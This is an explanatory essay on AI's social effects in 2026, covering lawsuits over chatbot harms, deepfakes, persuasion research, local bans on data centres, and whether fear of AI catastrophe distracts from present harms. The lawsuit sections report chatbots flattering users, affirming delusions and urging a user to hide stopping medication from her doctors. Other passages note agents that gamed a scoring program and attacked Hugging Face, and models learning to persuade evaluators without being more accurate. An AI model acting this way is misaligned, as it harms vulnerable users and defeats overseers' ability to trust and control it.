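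Some of the victims were adults, so protections that apply only to minors would not have helped them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among eight of the early cases, three of them adults aged 23, 26 and 48. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports on a separate suit, in which the mother of a 40-year-old Colorado man accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to foster "unhealthy dependencies".

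Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled only that the estate's suit could proceed at the same time as a state suit by his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

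A chatbot maker's liability now depends heavily on whether the law treats the chatbot as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. Lawyers disagree about what an earlier case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, decided. The court treated the chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court examined the claims' merits.

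Even if the families win, their cases won't show how common the harm is, because a court decides only what ChatGPT contributed to one death. At a suicide rate of ten per 100,000 people a year, about 50,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to a chatbot about it beforehand. To learn whether chatbots raise or lower the total, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

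### Did the company intend it?

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether ChatGPT's sycophancy was an accident. If the Raines are right that ChatGPT worked as designed, then it was aligned with the company's wishes, and the fault lay in those wishes. In that case, better alignment techniques would not have helped Adam, because the company would have used them to build the same product.

Eight state attorneys general made a similar argument when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also describe sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

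OpenAI's conduct in April 2025 supports its own account, since a company that wanted that much flattery probably would not have withdrawn it in four days. But it kept GPT-4o, which critics still found too agreeable, in its consumer app until 13 February 2026. The company may not have intended the flattery but may have tolerated a milder form because users kept coming back. If so, engineers could reduce it, but only if managers accepted some loss of use.

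Retiring GPT-4o may not have ended the problem either. In one of the 33 cases, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death to his 15-year-old son Mathias, who first told it about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026. If that is true and Mathias was using the ordinary app, a later model wrote those messages.

The attorneys general also cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. The lawsuit therefore covers both a flattering chatbot and disobedient agents. In both cases, training rewarded a measure of success (users' approval for the chatbot, a marking program's score for the agents) and produced behaviour that OpenAI says it didn't want.

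### When the user means harm

Sexual deepfakes need a different explanation. A group of women is suing Elon Musk's AI company over fake sexual images of them that people made with its chatbot, Grok. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The women neither designed Grok nor asked it for the images, so a definition of alignment that mentions only designers and users leaves them out.

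AI law can cover deepfakes. The European Union has banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The ban is too recent to have shown results. It will probably be easiest to enforce against companies that offer image generators to the public, and hardest against people who run downloaded models at home.

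Another remedy is provenance, meaning a record attached to a file that shows who made it and with what software. This could help a newspaper check a video of a politician, though a forger can remove the record and many genuine files have none. It does much less for a woman whose classmates share a fake nude image of her, because the image humiliates her even if they know it is fake.

Sometimes the software detects a dangerous user and people have to decide what to do. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. Plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits say that two employees had seen a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI replies that the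 case did not meet its threshold for contacting them and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas*, 2026).

In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss those suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone and that free speech protects conversations with chatbots. Nobody disputes that the automated system flagged the account. The plaintiffs want a company to be more willing to report its customers, which would worry people who talk to chatbots about private matters. Better training of the model won't settle when a company should report a customer.

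### False news and persuasion

There is little sign that deepfakes have disrupted elections, though many people expected them to. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that AI disinformation had not become a serious problem in that election or in 2024. It argues that false stories make up a small share of what people see online and mostly reach those already inclined to believe them. If so, making false stories easier to produce changes little, because the number of people willing to believe them limits their effect.

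The institute opposes most AI regulation and offers no measurements of its own. False stories can move some votes in a close race without obviously disrupting the election. Still, widespread worry about deepfakes isn't evidence that they have swung a national election, and anyone who claims they have needs to provide some.

The evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

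These findings are consistent with the institute's view of elections, because participants in an experiment read the argument put to them, while voters can scroll past a fake video. But hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots, often about personal matters, so a campaign or government that could influence a popular chatbot's answers would already have an audience.

That would be misuse, but persuasion also matters for loss of control, because a model that can persuade a stranger to donate might also persuade an engineer to approve its work. People who oversee AI systems rely partly on what those systems tell them. Bengio and colleagues reported that human feedback can make a model better at convincing its evaluators without making its answers more accurate.

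### Whom do refusals protect?

Developers reward models for declining certain requests, such as requests for fake nude pictures. This refusal training is the main defence they build into the model against misuse. It probably stops many casual offenders, but determined ones can reword the request or download a model without safeguards.

Critics suspect that refusals protect companies more than people. The Raines say OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, make a similar complaint, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan to take her off her medication in about 25 days and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI's public rules firmly prohibit reproducing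 copyrighted text, while its guidance against medical advice carries less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

The comparison is embarrassing for OpenAI, but refusing to discuss suicide can do more harm than refusing to reproduce a novel. A user can buy the novel, while someone who mentions suicide and gets a flat refusal may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, by OpenAI's count, and many presumably get useful answers. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, and a month later it relaxed some of its restrictions on mental health.

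A ban on medication advice would have prevented the plan that Wan's parents describe, but it might also have prevented ChatGPT from warning her not to stop taking the drug without her neurologist's agreement. A model that would disagree with her could have given that warning. Refusal training doesn't teach a model to disagree with users, and training on users' approval can teach it to avoid disagreeing.

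## Does opposition to data centres have anything to do with safety?

Most opposition to data centres has little to do with technical AI safety. People mainly object to the effects on their water, electricity bills and surroundings, which don't depend on whether a model obeys its developers. But developers also need data centres to train their most capable models, and some safety proposals would limit computing power for that reason. A town that rejects a data centre could therefore slow the work that worries safety researchers, even if nobody there intended to.

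### What voters decided in November 2026

Opposition to data centres has moved more votes than any other objection to AI. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a summary for the election site Ballotpedia. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 46 wins out of 47. Much of the difference seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counts seven pauses on development and Bonatesta three.

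The 40 results have very different legal effects. The table groups them using Bonatesta's descriptions.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned most data centres, or only large ones | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Introduced zoning rules | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
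| Refused to open particular land to data centres | 5 |
| Rejected terms for a deal with a developer | 1 |
| Gave an opinion with no legal force | 9 |

Ohio had 21 of these measures, 11 of them bans. Most of the bans apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts of power. The state has no outright ban, although Talking Points Memo refers to "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio". The campaign group Conserve Ohio hopes to hold a statewide vote in 2027 on banning only sites above 25 megawatts. It had collected roughly 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

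WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that projects with permits will largely go ahead. But in Piqua, where voters banned large data centres and removed three city commissioners, officials don't know whether the ban affects a $1 billion site already under way for Meta. Urbana's ban may complicate a lawsuit by a developer that has offered the city $50 million to settle. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps fighting the lawsuit.

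Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of some 430 voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure, and a councilman feared losing tax revenue from a data centre already under construction. The man who proposed the measure said that, given the wording on the ballot, "even I would’ve voted no" (The Straits Times' *US midterms*). Wording may have mattered elsewhere too, as Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't.

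### Did data centres decide the election?

In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks usually share their exit polling, so the CBS figure probably isn't independent confirmation of NBC's.

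Yet Mills reports that when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%. Reason magazine reports that in an October NBC poll, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue.

Both sets of figures can be right because, as with extinction, people can call an issue serious and still rank others above it. Some who put the cost of living first may be thinking of data centres, which they blame for their electricity bills. Voters on a ballot measure don't have to rank data centres against other issues, so a landslide shows that most voters in the town agree, but not that they care more about data centres than about rent.

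It is less clear whether the issue won seats. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats for Congress, even after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats little to distinguish themselves by.

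### What opponents object to

In the August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Later polls found more opposition, such as the 76% in NBC's exit poll. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% the cost of utilities.

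These categories overlap. One respondent complained of noise, energy and the look of the buildings, and the researchers used the answer as an example of concern about quality of life. Even so, the low figure for utility costs doesn't fit well with Lundry's view that this was "an affordability election". Lundry may be right about places like Ohio, where WVXU's reporter met people already struggling with their bills, but wrong about why people elsewhere in the country object.

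The 13% come closest to raising a safety concern. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". General attitudes to AI probably also influence people who give other reasons. The CBS exit poll found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. In focus groups that Mills describes, people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

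Someone can oppose a data centre without objecting to AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she isn't against AI in general. She objects to tax incentives for developers and to how little say residents get, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Safety research can't address either objection.

### Electricity, water and bills

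Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that it was 4.4% in 2023 and would reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI.

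The local effect can be much larger. Many of the Ohio bans set the limit at 25 megawatts. A site that draws that much around the clock uses about 219 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 20,000 average American homes and more than many small towns.

A new data centre can raise other people's bills, depending on who pays for the equipment it needs. Imagine a utility that spends $500 million a year on power lines and stations and sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours, so these costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another billion kilowatt-hours. If the existing equipment is sufficient, the costs are spread over more sales and fall to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year and charges everyone for it, they rise to 11.7 cents. If the data centre pays the $200 million itself, other customers needn't pay more.

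There is good evidence that customers in Ohio have been paying more for electricity. Ohio belongs to PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. A local ban gives weak protection against higher bills, because residents who voted no will still help to pay for the extra capacity if the developer builds in another town on the same grid.

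Water is a more local problem. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres get rid of it by evaporating water, which takes about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. A 25-megawatt site cooled entirely this way would evaporate about 240,000 gallons a day, roughly what 800 American households use. That could strain a small town's supply in a dry summer but might have little effect on the supply of a town beside a large river. Sites can use much less water by cooling with air or by recirculating liquid, but air cooling usually takes more electricity.

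Some of the new rules target these effects directly. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A developer could avoid the ban by using a cooling system that needs less water, which would be a reasonable outcome for people who object to the water use.

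Supporters of data centres point to jobs and taxes. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which wants the investment, says data centres supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025 (WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*). But that total includes construction workers, whose jobs at a site end when it is finished.

### Why safety proposals limit computing power

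The chips that train frontier models are expensive and come from very few manufacturers, and large clusters of them need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Some proposals for international control therefore rely on inspecting chips, and some laws use computing power to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

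An inspector can estimate that number by multiplying the chip count by each chip's speed and running time. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which is realistic for a chip designed in 2022. A 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 of these chips, which together would do 10²⁵ calculations in 16 days.

So a site small enough to be legal in Piqua could train a model that European law already treats as potentially dangerous. Training today's best models there would be difficult, because they take far more computing power. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* notes that many developers who want to train or run AI are planning sites above 25 megawatts, so the Ohio bans affect them. But a company could link several smaller sites, with some loss of speed.

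A limit on training would apply to a model wherever its developer put the chips, while a local ban applies to a piece of land, whatever the computers on it do. Most data centres also run ordinary services, which Cygnal's founder told his focus groups include satellite navigation and Netflix. A town that bans large sites may keep out these services along with a training run, and the developer can move the training run to the next county. A strict limit on training would not help people who live beside a site that runs chatbots all night, because its fans are just as loud as a training site's.

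### Does delay buy time?

Someone worried about loss of control might welcome the bans anyway. If developers have fewer chips running next year than planned, more capable models may arrive later, giving researchers longer to learn how to oversee them. The bans may also add up. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and a representative of the industry's Data Center Coalition told WOWO that its members now have many questions about the state's attractiveness. The incoming governor of Texas wants an immediate statewide moratorium, which would matter far more than a ban in Piqua.

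This argument works only if a shortage of data centres slows training. Suppose a developer planned for 1,000 megawatts, 300 for training and 700 for serving customers, but gets only 800. It can keep all 300 for training and raise its prices until customer demand falls to 500. An AI company that believes it is in a race will probably protect its training runs first. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* predicts higher rents at existing sites as new ones get harder to build, and the largest AI companies can afford those rents better than a hospital or a small software firm can.

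The shortage could still slow training indirectly, because customers' payments help fund training. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warns that more moratoriums could threaten investment in AI. A safety researcher who wants development to slow down might welcome that. But slower construction would also leave less computing power for safety experiments, and the extra time would help only if researchers used it.

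The bans of November 2026 have probably delayed AI development very little so far. There were only 17, and many exempt existing projects. Moratoriums in several large states would be a stronger test of whether bans can cause delays, because developers couldn't quickly replace that much land and electricity.

### Where the building goes instead

Critics say the bans will push construction to other countries. The Cato Institute mentions Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia and Elon Musk's renewed talk of putting them in space. Neither example shows that American voters caused companies to look elsewhere. Google has customers in Asia and might have expanded there anyway. A developer rejected in Ohio may well find it easier to try Indiana than Malaysia. President Trump has also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

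If construction did move abroad, the effect on safety would depend on which rules the company escaped. A country with weak environmental law might allow a site to drain a river, so the harm that worried voters in Ohio would fall on other people. But rules about AI models often apply because of where the developer is based or sells its product, so an American company that trains a model in Malaysia can still owe duties under American law.

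Location matters more for enforcement. A government can send inspectors to a site on its own territory or cut off its electricity, but it needs another government's help to do this abroad. It may also have more trouble protecting a model's weights from theft when they are held abroad. Safety researchers who want governments to supervise training therefore have a reason to prefer large, visible sites in countries with capable regulators, while many local campaigners want nearly the opposite.

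### The objections of writers and artists

Many writers and artists object that AI companies trained models on their books and pictures without asking or paying them. Technical safety research doesn't address this objection, because a model can be honest, obedient and easy to switch off even if it was trained on people's work without their consent.

Courts and contracts are better suited to the problem. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books but could not build a permanent library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The settlement compensated authors but did not change how Claude behaves. A novelist who would have refused at any price would still object, like some of the voters in Ohio, that nobody asked her.

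## Does concern about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

In experiments with about 10,800 people, reading warnings of an AI catastrophe did not reliably make them less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. But the experiments can't show whether such warnings take grants or legislators' time away from present harms, and there is much less evidence on that.

### How the two camps fell out

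The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Before the arguments of 2023, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from pressing issues.

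AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing extinction a priority. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They argued that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from the internet and produced fluent text that readers could mistake for a sign of understanding. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had already lost her job in a dispute over the paper. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

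The argument became public and bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. The paper's authors rejected the letter within days. They said the harm came from people and companies using AI now, and that regulators should deal with those companies instead of imaginary digital minds.

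The one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war came two months later. Nature responded with an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article disputing the editorial, the Washington Post ran a similar piece a week later that called the danger purely hypothetical. Gebru said at a conference that June that many people warning about AI were also investing heavily in it.

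In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further, arguing that the search for artificial general intelligence came out of a group of related ideologies, which they linked to the eugenics movement. One of these is longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a central moral task. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Gebru and Torres's paper as an example of researchers in one field rejecting the other's whole approach, and warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. A researcher can worry about a disaster that could kill people alive today without being a longtermist. The danger of extinction could also still be real even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the fear of it came from.

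### What it might distract from

People who call concern about extinction a distraction may mean several things. They may mean that the public will stop caring about biased loan decisions, that researchers will lose grants and talented students to AI safety, or that legislators will spend their limited time on disasters that might never happen. Or they may mean, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues, that AI companies talk about existential risk to seem responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they do now.

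*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds little support for most versions of the claim that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. The researchers concede there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data might be a priority for someone worried about bias but close to useless to someone worried about extinction. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the team isn't neutral in this dispute, but readers can check most of their points.

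Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint. Yudkowsky has said that smaller, present-day issues derailed the work of keeping AI from killing everyone. In this view, a government that has passed a law on deepfakes may think it has dealt with AI, and a company that has stopped its chatbot from giving racist answers may call the chatbot safe.

California in 2024 is a better example of present harms drawing attention away from extinction than of the reverse. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill overlooked smaller models that could be just as disruptive. He also said it might burden the state's AI companies, so he might have vetoed it even if there had been no present harms to address. He signed a narrower law on frontier models the following year.

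### What people thought after reading the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how these narratives affect public attention. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

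Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. The second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

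Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how ratings differed between people who had read about catastrophe and people who had read nothing.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
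| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses. If none of the 69 had been true, three or four of the unadjusted p-values would still have fallen below 0.05 by chance.

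Headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harms rose too, though most of these increases were too small to distinguish from chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone could reasonably cite it as evidence of distraction, but the larger third study found no such fall, which suggests that it was a fluke. However, half of the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

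Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two kinds about the same, which is surprising because existential harms would be catastrophic for humanity. Perhaps people who rated harms like discrimination near the top of the scale had little room left to rate existential harms higher.

People can also say they are very worried about everything on a rating scale, but money and time are limited. A legislator who spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim about public concern, but they don't settle the claims about research, politics and companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, interprets them in much the same way. The experiments also measured what people thought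 just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect.

In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. This claim is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the results better.

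### Which warnings make people want to act

Concern about extinction may not distract the public much from present harms because it motivates few people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling. Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between messages.

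Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which did about equally well regardless of wording. Existential risk came last, ranking worst or second-worst in most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth of six. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health, so three messages may be too few to judge a theme.

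The method also gives only relative scores, so one theme would have come first even if none of the messages would have got anyone to sign a petition. People also don't always act on the worries they choose in a survey. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that want to influence the public, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. But they take extinction seriously and had no obvious reason to want it to come last, which makes that result more believable. They suggest using people's concern about jobs and children to build support for measures against AI risks in general. If campaigners follow this advice, present harms will get more publicity because some people fear extinction.

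They also offer psychological reasons for the result, such as the tendency to avoid thinking about death, but the survey can't show why people preferred some messages to others. It also took place before AI agents broke into real companies in 2026, so messages about losing control might do better now.

### Research money and political time

Research on AI's present harms can receive a smaller share of funding and still receive more money. Suppose that funders give $100 million a year to research on AI's harms, $80 million of it for present ones. Fear of extinction then attracts new donors, and the total rises to $300 million, half of it for present harms. The share for present harms falls from 80% to 50%, but the amount rises from $80 million to $150 million. Fear of extinction would have reduced funding for present harms only if the new donors would otherwise have funded work on bias or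 privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023, and that AI ethics organisations kept getting grants. In November 2023, for instance, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work focused on present harms. This evidence rules out a sudden collapse, but it can't show how much the organisations would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

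The evidence on how politicians spend their time is similar. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the argument, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as more distant dangers. A few days later, the British government held a summit that concentrated on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the summit with climate summits, which deal with global warming and leave local air pollution to national governments.

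That is a fair defence of one meeting, but the narrow focus has lasted. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of that summit, dropped bias, privacy and some other present harms from its 2026 edition. This is probably the clearest case of an official body turning from present harms to more extreme ones. A critic could call it a "visibility gap". According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use that term for the way influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Other bodies have the opposite gap. Roytburg and Miller point out that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness at length but doesn't deal with long-term catastrophe.

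The American government's sharpest turn against work on bias had little to do with concern about extinction. In 2025, Donald Trump issued orders against "woke AI" and disparate impact that directly opposed this work, and his administration would probably have issued them even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who sees AI as a normal technology, used to argue that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. After Hoes and Gilardi published their study, he said he had been wrong and had dropped the argument more than a year earlier. He doesn't think it has held up for political coalitions either. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they generally don't want to work together. This is his judgment, not a measurement, but he still criticizes predictions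 of catastrophe, so he had little reason to concede the point.

### How separate are the two fields?

Two studies have measured how separate safety and ethics research are. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers about other topics. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 contained both.

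They then looked at who had written papers together, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Their figures imply that about 46.9% of collaborations were between safety researchers, 36.2% between ethics researchers and 16.9% between the two camps.

Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels and confirmed that this was more separation than chance would produce. But people usually write papers with others in their own specialty. Without a similar figure for other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, it is hard to say whether 83.1% is unusually high.

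Some of their other results make the gap look smaller. They counted how many pairs of researchers were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. This was true of 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. But it was true of only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was about as far from other ethics researchers as from the other camp. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had also used terms from both keyword lists, which may mean that they had written about both subjects.

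Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They couldn't get the full text of 19 papers, which left 3,536. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full texts and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it deals with the other field's arguments and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

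| Category | Deals with the other field's arguments | Brings the concerns together | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Disengagement thus accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score doesn't show a refusal. A paper on why an image classifier fails in fog has no particular reason to discuss racial justice. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing.

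The scores are somewhat uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers by hand and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was mediocre at first, at 0.48 for dealing with the other field's arguments and 0.38 for bringing concerns together. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised human scores were no longer independent of the model. The check also included only 100 of the papers in the largest category, so the 95.4% is more reliable as a rough estimate than as an exact figure.

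Open hostility was rare in research papers. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, and 26 of them came from ethics. Some argued that fears of losing control depend on AI having abilities that the systems in use often lack. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't examine social media or internet forums, where people may be less polite.

The fields overlap most on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human values. About a quarter of the bridging papers and over a third of the confrontational ones discussed how to train a model on people's preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers tended to apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a chatbot should follow. The confrontational ones questioned whether anyone could combine disputed values into a single target. Neither group discussed making models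 robust against attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

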